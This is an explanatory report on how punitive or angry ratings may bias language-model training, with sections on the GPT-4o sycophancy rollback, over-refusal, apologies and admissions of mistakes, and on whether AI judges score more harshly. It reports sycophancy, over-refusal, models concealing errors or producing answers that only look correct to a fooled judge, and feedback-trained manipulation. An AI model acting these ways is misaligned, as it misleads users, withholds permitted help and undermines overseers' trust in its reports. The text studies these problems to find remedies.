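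A bad update can look successful when the users who dislike it leave. Suppose a chatbot becomes more flattering, which 700 of 1,000 users like and 300 dislike. If everyone is equally likely to rate it, the approval rate is 70 percent. If half of those who dislike the change then leave, the rate among the remaining 850 users rises to 82 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A company that mistook this rise for growing approval might make the next version even more flattering.

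Users leaving can instead reduce the punitive bias in the ratings. If the users who punish lapses most harshly are the first to leave, the remaining ratings become milder. The company still loses those users and any fair complaints they would have made.

Other users stay but change how they use the model. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed a chatbot flattering them and then used it only for practical tasks. Their later ratings would be about work such as spreadsheets and code, so those ratings would no longer correct the flattery.

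A model's behavior may also affect who uses it. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from the 2023 LMSYS logs. Across 24 models, software detected harassment by users in 0.5 to 7.2 percent of conversations. Most of this variation was already present in users' first messages, before the model had answered. A model that receives a lot of anger may therefore have attracted angrier users, in which case retraining it to be more apologetic wouldn't address the cause.

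### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

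The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because it can favor agreeable answers.

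A small change in weights can produce this result even if the ratings stay the same. Suppose an honest correction scores 1 point higher than a flattering answer on the main signal and 2 points lower on user feedback. If the weights are 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for user feedback, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points lower. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI didn't publish its own.

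The usual safeguards didn't stop the update. Most of OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and later regret acting on it, but the original rating stays in the data.

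*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already shown that models trained on simulated user feedback could develop harmful, targeted behaviors. The training used KTO, the method for single good-or-bad verdicts, and another standard technique. The result supports OpenAI's explanation, though the experiment involved no real users.

The GPT-4o update is good evidence that user feedback can push a deployed model in a harmful direction, but not that users retaliated against moral lapses. OpenAI doesn't report what the thumbs-down ratings were for, and users can prefer agreement without being angry. The sycophancy was itself a moral lapse, and users in the live test apparently rewarded it, which suggests they punished too little rather than too much. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it's unclear from its account how much the ratings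 contributed.

OpenAI's staff stopped the damage from outside the automatic training loop. They monitored the model over the weekend, looked at users' feedback among other evidence, and decided to restore the old version. Another round of training on the same ratings might have made the model more sycophantic.

### More refusals

A model that receives heavy penalties for lapses could avoid the penalties by refusing more requests. But developers also deliberately train models to refuse some requests, and this can cause over-refusal even without punitive ratings.

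*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models that had been through full training refused 23.9 percent of questions on sensitive topics, such as gender equality, religious tolerance and the acceptance of gay people, compared with 12.4 percent of harmless questions, such as how important family is.

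The models often seemed to have the information they refused to give. Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers when it refused. Their agreement with the human surveys scored 0.718 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.690 for the sensitive questions the models answered. The gap is small and is based on 29 questions, but it appeared in 19 of 23 models.

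When the refusals increased during training suggests that they came from deliberate training. The open model OLMo-32B refused 9 percent of the sensitive questions after learning to imitate example answers. It refused 19 percent after DPO, which trains on comparisons, and 36 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These rewards come from automatic checks, so angry users can't explain the last increase. A model's size had no clear relationship with its excess refusals, and GPT-5 had almost no excess refusals. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training recipe matters most.

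Even accurate safety data can teach a model to refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked how strongly training on one prompt affected a model's responses to others. Training a model to refuse toxic requests also made it refuse harmless requests that looked similar. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also describes over-refusal in models that learned from correct safety labels. Over-refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of whether raters were too harsh.

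Angry users may even push a model toward fewer refusals, since they often dislike refusals that are correct. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts sometimes penalized valid refusals. Filtering out the data responsible barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the penalty. By the covariance rule, training increases refusals only if they tend to score better than helpful answers, and users seem more likely to rate them worse. Paid raters are a more plausible source of punitive over-refusal, because they don't need the help that the model refuses to give.

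Public anger can also change a model through company policy. After the false tip in Philadelphia, Anthropic modified the model's training, although no user had rated the tip. If a company responds to outrage by adding too many refusals to its safety data, the resulting over-refusal looks the same as over-refusal caused by harsh ratings. A developer could separate the two causes by training copies of a model on identical safety data and varying only the share of punitive ratings, but no known study has done this.

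### Apologies and agreement

A model can also avoid a bad rating by appeasing the user. People's preference for agreement could encourage this, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that any single feature of an answer changed its chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percent, and that the reward model also favored truthful answers. Whether training produces appeasement or honesty therefore depends on which gets better ratings when they conflict.

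When users challenge them, current models often soften their tone more than they change their claims. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with replies such as "That's completely false" and collected 32,340 responses. The models validated the user in 85 percent of responses but kept their original claim in 65 percent. They apologized in 33 percent, and in 59 percent of those apologies, or about one in five responses overall, they kept the original claim.

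The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 percent of responses, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. Training on human feedback evidently doesn't always produce appeasement. Alnasser and colleagues didn't compare different kinds of feedback, so we can't tell from their results whether punitive ratings caused any of the apologies. An apology can also be the right response when the user's objection is fair.

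Apologies don't seem to calm users reliably. In the LMSYS logs, Zeng and colleagues found hostile language in 3.2 percent of the messages that followed an apology and 1.7 percent of those that followed other answers. Models apologize more when something has gone wrong, so the mistake may have caused both the apology and the hostility. The association weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers controlled for whether the user had already been hostile. In a checked sample, 57 percent of genuine apologies only deflected the complaint.

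By contrast, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that apologies were the strongest positive predictor of whether students kept using the chatbot. The study's examples often include a correction, such as the right average for a set of scores, so students may have stayed because of the correction rather than the apology. The two findings are also about different behaviors, because an annoyed user can insult a chatbot and still keep talking to it.

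If empty apologies keep people talking, a company that counts a continued conversation as a success could train its model to give more of them. Nie and colleagues chose training examples using two user signals, one of which was a prediction of whether the user would continue. But if users give the apology a thumbs-down as well, training on the ratings would discourage it. Heavy penalties could therefore produce more apologies or fewer, and nobody has measured which is more common.

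### Less willingness to admit mistakes

Penalizing failures can train a model to hide them. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7 and notice a hidden mistake half the time. They give the answer a 6 if they miss the mistake and a 1 if they notice it, so hiding a mistake earns an average of 3.5. Admitting the mistake scores higher than hiding it if raters give that answer a 4, but much lower if they are angry enough to give it a 1. They can't fix this by punishing hidden mistakes more, because the ones they notice already get the lowest score. Training reinforces the behavior that scores higher, even if the model doesn't understand this calculation.

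In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested how training that rewards only success affects whether models admit failure. Their small models had to combine four numbers to reach a target, and had already learned to report when they failed. During further training, a program rewarded correct solutions and ignored whether the model admitted a failure. The training method rewards or penalizes each answer as a whole, so when a failed answer ended in an honest admission, it penalized the admission too.

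In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, shielding the admission from this blame raised the rate of admissions by an average of 19 percentage points. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, but the pilot was very small. Later experiments with up to 20 pairs didn't show that shielding made the rate more consistent across runs.

Whether training on success made a model more or less honest about its mistakes was largely a matter of chance. Before training, the main model admitted 68 percent of its failures on the test problems. After 20 separate training runs, the average was 63 percent, with admissions rising in ten runs and falling in the other ten. The results ranged from 26 to 90 percent, although the models solved a similar share of the problems. A company that tested only its new model's accuracy could therefore miss a large change in its honesty.

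These penalties came from a program that checked arithmetic. It can't be angry and never gives partial credit for honesty, so the experiment shows what can happen to admissions when nobody rewards them. Human raters might reward an admission, or they might punish it along with the mistake.

OpenAI has tried rewarding a model's answers separately from its admissions of mistakes. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 first answers a request and then, when asked, writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. One reward model scores the answer, and another scores only the report's honesty. Admitting to a broken instruction raises the report's score and can't lower the answer's score.

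In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about a fifth if it broke them in 20 percent of cases, and about one in eighteen if it broke them in 80 percent. OpenAI describes the method as a small-scale proof of concept that reveals bad behavior but doesn't prevent it.

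In another test, OpenAI trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model increasingly gave answers that only looked correct, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because honesty was the easiest way to earn the separate reward for confessions. This suggests that harsh penalties for bad answers need not suppress confessions if confessions have their own reward. That protection might weaken if users saw the confessions and gave them angry ratings that were used in training.

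Developers can also teach admissions directly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training examples in which a model answers a factual question wrongly and then, when a user asks if it was telling the truth, says that it wasn't. The order of training may matter, because Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions can make them more common only while the model still produces some. If harsh feedback has already eliminated them, there are none to reward.

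### Could one company's incident affect another's ratings?

Anger at one company's model could also affect the feedback that another company's model learns from. Manoli and colleagues tested how one AI's wrongdoing changes people's views of other AIs. In their first study, 720 Americans read about an assistant at a company, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malware as an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things.

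The table shows the average ratings for the wider group. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and the groups were all AIs and all humans.

| Group judged | After a neutral act | After an immoral act |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad chatbot damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants slightly more than one bad human assistant damaged that of human assistants, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second study, Ezal's behavior affected people's views of all AIs but not of all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

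The double standard is in how much people changed their opinions. Even after reading about the immoral AI, they thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They also have a lifetime of experience with other humans, so one story gives them little reason to change their view of humanity. The comparison between two kinds of assistant is fairer, and it shows no clear double standard.

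Manoli and colleagues also cite 13 experiments by Longoni and others on government welfare programs, with more than 3,000 participants. One algorithm's mistake lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than one person's mistake lowered their opinion of other people. These mistakes were not deliberate, so they are closer to most of what chatbot users complain about.

News of the false tip in Philadelphia, then, plausibly made some people think worse of chatbots from Google or OpenAI. That they also gave those chatbots lower ratings is conjecture. Both of Manoli and colleagues' studies measured attitudes just after people had read a story, and neither included questions about companies. A user who needs help with a spreadsheet may distrust AI in general and still give a good answer a thumbs-up.

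If ratings did fall, the effect on training would depend on which answers lost points. A general drop would cancel out when raters compare two answers from the same model. But a company that released an update in the same week and looked only at the thumbs-up rate could wrongly blame the update for the drop. Live tests like those at Meta avoid this mistake by giving the old and new versions to different users at the same time, so the news affects both.

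Suspicion of a specific behavior would do more damage. After reading about the false tip, users might object whenever any company's AI offers to fill in an online form, even if they had asked it to. Ratings would fall only for those answers, and training could teach a model to avoid forms because of something a competitor's model had done. Researchers could look for this by having people rate the same stored answers before and after an incident. If ratings fell for answers about forms but not for answers about recipes, that would be evidence that the anger had spread to a specific behavior.

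## Can punitive bias be detected and corrected?

To detect punitive bias, researchers would have to collect ratings of the same answers under conditions they control, because a harsh rating alone doesn't show whether the rater was punishing the model. The audit for rater stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed looks only at a model's answers, so it couldn't show why a model refuses too much.

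### An experiment with a calm second rating

Suppose participants take a paid quiz with an assistant that sends them written answers. Some answers are sound, while others contain an ordinary error (a wrong date), a minor lapse (an invented source) or a serious lapse (a false claim to have checked a figure). The ordinary error and the minor lapse cost the participant the same part of the bonus, so the lost money alone can't explain a difference between their ratings.

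Half the participants learn that the assistant is a person, and half that it is an AI. The experimenter can avoid lying to them by having a person and an AI each send the same scripted answers. Within each group, half take the quiz and lose money when an answer is bad, while the others are bystanders to a stranger's quiz. Everyone scores the assistant's answers from 1 to 7, using guidelines that specify a deduction for each kind of flaw. Two weeks later, after the experimenter has repaid the lost bonuses, everyone scores the same answers again.

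The second rating shows how much of a deduction fades once the anger has passed, but scores also change for other reasons. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Such random changes mostly cancel out in an average over many people, unless the researcher retests only the harshest ratings. Those include a disproportionate number of scores that were low by chance, which would tend to rise the second time even if nobody had been angry. The researcher should therefore have people repeat every rating, including those of sound answers.

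The timing of questions about anger also matters. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Outraged AI* that people playing a punishment game punished somewhat more just after reporting their feelings than just after solving a math problem on a similar grid. Participants should therefore score the answer before describing their feelings.

### What would count as bias?

The table shows invented results for the participants who lost money. Each figure is the average number of points they took off.

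| Answer | Guidelines | Human assistant | AI assistant | AI, two weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary error | 2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Minor lapse | 2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Serious lapse | 4 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

By the human-parity standard, the AI loses 1.0 point more than the person for the minor lapse. But it also loses 0.3 points more when its answer is sound, which is a general penalty for being an AI. Niszczota and Antoniou found a similar penalty when people judged even splits of money. Subtracting the 0.3 points leaves 0.7 points of punitive bias for the minor lapse and only 0.2 for the serious one.

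By the instruction standard, participants deducted 1.6 points too many from the AI for the minor lapse. They also deducted 0.4 too many for the ordinary error, so they were slightly strict in general, which leaves 1.2 points specific to the lapse. The same calculation gives 0.5 points for the human assistant. These raters would be punitive toward both assistants by this standard, and more so toward the AI.

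Two weeks later, the excess for the AI's minor lapse has fallen from 1.2 points to 0.6, as the anger or the memory of the lost bonus has faded. The remaining 0.6 could reflect a settled belief that AIs should never invent sources, which a cooling-off period wouldn't change. A calm rating is therefore a useful comparison, but it can still be biased.

Ratings alone can't show bias by the corrective standard, so the experimenter would have to train separate copies of a model on the first ratings, the second ratings and the deductions in the guidelines, then count each copy's lapses and needless refusals. If the first ratings led to more needless refusals than the second but just as many lapses, their extra harshness was bias. If they led to fewer lapses and no more needless refusals, the second, calm ratings were too lenient. Identical training can produce very different models, as it did in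 the experiment by Feng and colleagues, so each condition would need several copies, which would be expensive.

The bystanders' ratings would show which feedback needs correcting. If the only people who rated too harshly were those who had lost money, the developer should worry about feedback from users. If bystanders were just as harsh, the developer should also worry about feedback from paid raters.

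The rating part of the experiment is affordable. If the difference between a person's deductions for a lapse and for a sound answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 75 people per label would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.7 points between labels. Detecting a gap of 0.3 points with the same probability would take about 390 people per label.

### Separate scores for harm and usefulness

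A rater who gives a single overall score has to decide how much a lie should count against good help. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters about each quality separately. In the tax example, a rater might give the helpful answer with the small lie 6 out of 7 for usefulness and 2 for honesty, and the polite refusal 2 for usefulness and 7 for honesty.

The developer then chooses the weights. If usefulness counts for 70 percent, the helpful answer scores 4.8 and the refusal 3.5. An angry rater who lowers the honesty score from 2 to 1 reduces the helpful answer to 4.5, so it still wins. With equal weights, the refusal wins by 4.5 to 4.0 even if the honesty score stays at 2. Separate scales limit how much one rater's anger can change the result, but the developer still has to decide how much the lie should count.

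Separate scales also provide a test for punitive bias. If people give the same tax help a lower usefulness score when it comes with an irrelevant lie, their disapproval of the lie is affecting how they rate usefulness. Using separate scales requires at least one extra judgment per answer. Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure whether separate scales reduce harshness or improve a reward model.

They also suggest an "unsure" option, so that raters without an opinion don't have to make one up. Earlier survey research found that such options can dramatically change the distribution of answers. But an angry rater is probably not unsure, so the option should reduce random ratings more than punitive ones. It may also leave developers with the least data on difficult moral cases, where raters hesitate most.

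Making raters justify their scores may work better against anger. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) cites research by Lerner and others in which anger made people blame and punish more in legal-style cases, but the effect was weaker when instructions made them feel accountable. A rating form could require a written reason for any deduction the guidelines don't call for. This would slow raters down, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI answers.

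### Are inconsistent raters the punitive ones?

Another remedy is to ask raters some questions twice and give less weight to raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of the items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. In a fuller check, raters judge 20 to 30 percent of the items again after a week or two, and researchers interview some of the raters. This roughly doubles the cost.

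Raters are inconsistent often enough to make such checks worthwhile. PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in it with essentially the same meaning. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to one version of a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other.

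Removing inconsistent raters would make the ratings harsher. The more consistent half of the raters scored the requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and keeping only consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of the requests. The scale may explain part of this, because a rater who scores every weapons request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer can't assume that harsh raters are careless or that removing careless raters will make the ratings milder.

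A rater with a stable punitive bias would also pass the consistency check, because someone who always takes off 3 points too many for a lie is consistent. The check can detect anger that comes and goes, but detecting a stable bias requires comparing the ratings with the guidelines or with ratings of a human's answers.

### Teaching the reward model with extra pairs

Developers can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested a way to do this for five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, the researchers started with existing comparisons in which neither answer showed it. They had a language model rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, for example by filling the answer with jargon, then paired the rewrite with the original winner and labeled the winner as still better. They trained reward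 models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons.

After the correction, the reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The models and people also differed less in how often they preferred answers with a given feature, with the average gap falling from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed, so the correction didn't noticeably harm their other judgments.

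Disagreement fell on average, including by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The original reward models already preferred flattering answers less often than people did, and the extra pairs made them prefer those answers even less often. A developer therefore needs to know which way a reward model is biased before correcting it. Correcting in the wrong direction is a particular danger for moral lapses, because people tend to judge AI too harshly for some and too leniently for others by the human-parity standard.

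Applying the method directly to lapses would make punitive bias worse, because adding a lie to each rejected answer would train the reward model to penalize lies more when the penalty is already too large. The developer could instead add pairs in which a helpful answer with a small lie is preferred to a needless refusal, but those pairs might also train the reward model to treat small lies as acceptable.

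It would be safer to correct the habits that harsh ratings might teach by accident. After the false tip in Philadelphia, for instance, raters might mark down any answer in which an AI fills in a form. The developer could take an answer that truthfully submits a form at the user's request, have a language model write a version that refuses to fill it in, and record the truthful submission as the winner. This would teach the reward model that the lapse was the invented sighting and that filling in forms is harmless. The researchers didn't try this, and their results for jargon don't show that it would work for moral lapses.

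These pairs would still not determine how many points the reward model should deduct for a small lie. The correction by Shapira and colleagues would not determine this either. It can prevent training from making a behavior more common, but it can't restore the preferences of fair raters. To set the right penalty, the developer needs an estimate of the bias, such as the one the quiz experiment would provide.

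### Should developers discard angry feedback?

The most direct remedy is to detect angry feedback and ignore it. In the tax example, 30 percent of the ratings were punitive, and the trained model gave the helpful answer 24 percent of the time instead of 99. If a filter removed 80 percent of the punitive ratings and, by mistake, 10 percent of the fair ones, the trained model would give the helpful answer 96 percent of the time. If the developer instead kept every rating but counted the punitive ones half as much, the model would give the helpful answer 79 percent of the time.

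These figures assume that the angry raters were wrong. Suppose instead that the lie was serious but well hidden. The 30 percent of raters who noticed it were angry because it could have gotten someone fined, and the rest were calm because they missed it. The votes and the filter's effect would be the same, but the filter would now teach the model to tell the lie 96 percent of the time.

Anger can thus be a sign that a rater noticed something others missed. This is especially likely with users, who might, for example, learn that a source was invented when a teacher rejects their essay. A paid rater who never looks the source up has no reason to be angry. A developer who removed angry feedback would lose some of the best-informed complaints along with the unfair ones.

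*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) adds to this objection. In the study, the language model Gemini 3 Flash damaged good answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. The same model and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without feedback explaining how to fix them. Both models also tried to improve real answers that users had complained about, again with or without feedback. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

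| Answers | Model revising them | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Damaged on purpose | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Damaged on purpose | Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

On the damaged answers, even feedback that only marked the answer as wrong raised the success rate, by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. A thumbs-down contains about as much information, so an angry complaint can be useful even if the user explains nothing.

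The evidence is stronger for the damaged answers than for the real complaints. A language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem, and its judgments agreed well with human checks on the damaged answers but only weakly on the real complaints. Feedback on the damaged answers was always correct, whereas an angry user can be mistaken. The models used the feedback only to revise answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this, and they did not separate angry feedback from calm feedback.

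A developer could keep the information in angry feedback and discard only the harshness. When a user leaves an angry thumbs-down, a second person could check whether the complaint is true and score the answer using the guidelines. The thumbs-down would trigger the review, but the reviewer would set the penalty. This requires an extra judgment for each complaint, but even a small number of corrections can matter, as they did when Peng and colleagues corrected the labels of complaints about justified refusals.

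Reviews could introduce their own bias, because the answers angry users report aren't a random sample. If users complain about an AI's lies more than about its wrong dates, reviewers will see more lies, and the model will get more training on them. The developer would also need to review some answers that nobody complained about.

### Would AI judges be fairer?

Developers could use a language model instead of people to score answers. A lost bonus or a bad morning can't affect its scores, and it can apply the same guidelines to a million answers, but it may still score more harshly than people do.

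In the main experiment of *Outraged AI*, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four language models acted as observers who could punish unfair splits. Each person or model saw 60 splits of 30 points between two players, ranging from 15:15 to 20:10. Punishing took everything from the player who had made the split, and the observer had to give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to do it.

All four models punished more often than people. Liu, Dai and colleagues report the difference as odds ratios, which are each model's odds of punishing divided by people's odds. The ratios were 34.8 for GPT-3.5, 11.7 for o3-mini and 44.9 for DeepSeek-R1. If people had punished in 20 percent of cases, these ratios would correspond to punishment rates of about 90, 75 and 92 percent, so DeepSeek-R1 would have punished about 4.6 times as often as people, not 45 times.

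The fourth ratio, 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3, doesn't match the coefficient reported for it. An odds ratio should equal $e^B$, where $B$ is the coefficient in the statistical model. This holds for the other three models, apart from rounding, but DeepSeek-V3's coefficient of 18.33 would give an odds ratio of about 91 million. A coefficient that large often means that one group made the same choice nearly every time, so the statistical model can't produce a stable estimate. Both figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 punished more than people did, but neither reliably measures how much more.

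The models also distinguished less between degrees of unfairness. People punished more as the splits became more unequal, while the models' rate of punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high. A judge that scored answers this way would penalize a trivial lapse almost as heavily as a serious one.

The rules of the game make this look more extreme than it might be elsewhere. An observer who found a 16:14 split slightly unfair could only let it pass or take all 16 points, so the models had no way to give a milder punishment. The points the models spent were also imaginary, while the human players' points counted toward real pay. This may be one reason the models were less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. An AI judge scoring answers from 1 to 7 could make finer distinctions, but it would also lose nothing by punishing.

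Language models may also be harsher on other machines than on people. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories about traffic accidents caused by a human driver or an automated car. One story was new, so the models couldn't have seen it in training. In it, the driver or car swerves to avoid another vehicle and kills a pedestrian. The table shows the average blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

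| Judge | Human driver | Automated car |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |

The gap between blame for the automated car and blame for the human driver was about twice as large for GPT-4 as for people. GPT-4 blamed the automated car almost exactly as much as people did, but it was more lenient toward the human driver. It therefore counts as more biased than people by the human-parity standard, but not when its ratings of the car are compared directly with theirs.

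The question about the car also asked about its manufacturer, so some of the extra blame may have been meant for the manufacturer. In another of the studies, GPT-4 rated a driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than a human driver's, but it didn't hold the car more responsible. Chu and colleagues add that a higher standard for machines might be justified, for instance because it pressures companies to improve a new technology. A developer who accepted that argument would have to include the higher standard in the judge's guidelines, because treating machines and humans the same would no longer be the right standard.

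Chu and colleagues collected their data in 2023, and the newest model in *Outraged AI* came out in May 2025. More recent studies haven't repeated either experiment exactly, and their results are mixed. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini on how observers react when someone breaks a social norm. The models described observers as more punitive, less restrained and less empathetic than people did. Yet most of the commercial models rated the wrongness of the acts about as people did, and Claude rated it lower. An AI judge could therefore have a moderate view of a lapse and still overestimate how severely human raters would punish it, which would matter if its task were to predict their ratings.

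*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that models used the ends of a scale more than people did. Claude and GPT-4o evaluated a person who had either made a judgment from statistics or treated everyone as equal. Claude was harsher than people were when the person had used statistics, and kinder when the person had treated everyone as equal. When the models could give the person up to 30 cents, they gave either 0 or 15, while people used the whole range.

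In medicine, most models were more lenient than people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked who should get a kidney, a patient who had never harmed their own health or one who had but had since stopped. About 68 percent of people chose the first patient. Most of the 19 model configurations did not hold the second patient's past against them, and the models rated doing so as more unfair than people did. The models were judging people, not AIs, and a patient who harms their own health hasn't wronged anyone else. But the result is still hard to reconcile with a general tendency in models to punish.

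A model's behaviour can also depend on its size and on small changes to the prompt. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public goods game in which a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) mostly punished players who gave little. A model with 3 billion showed almost no such pattern. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 openly available models on several games. Swapping the order of two actions in the prompt reduced one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. Developers should therefore retest an AI judge after changing its model or prompt.

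Emotional prompts are a particular risk. In *Outraged AI*, three of the four models punished more when they first had to report their feelings, and the increase was larger than in people. *Sparks of Rationality* found that steering the model Qwen3 toward anger made it choose harsher punishments in legal cases. An AI judge should therefore be asked which guideline an answer broke, not how the answer makes it feel.

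AI judges can also miss what makes users angry. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took real complaints where only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model to choose the better revision. It chose the corrected one in 34 percent of cases when Gemini had written the revisions and 54 percent when Qwen had. It seemed to be swayed by improvements in style. If only the user who complained can see the mistake, an AI judge may dismiss a justified low rating as too harsh.

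A bias in an AI judge would also affect every score it gave. If a single judge deducted 2.5 points too many for the small lie in the tax example, the helpful answer would score 2 points below the refusal, and the trained model would almost never give it. With human raters, only some of whom were punitive, the model still gave the helpful answer about a quarter of the time.

A bias in one AI judge is easier to measure than a bias spread across thousands of people. A developer could run most of the quiz experiment on the judge in an afternoon, by attributing the same answers to a person or an AI and varying the severity of the lapse. If the judge took off too many points, the developer could rewrite its instructions and run the test again. The developer would still need human ratings to check whether the judge had detected the lapses.
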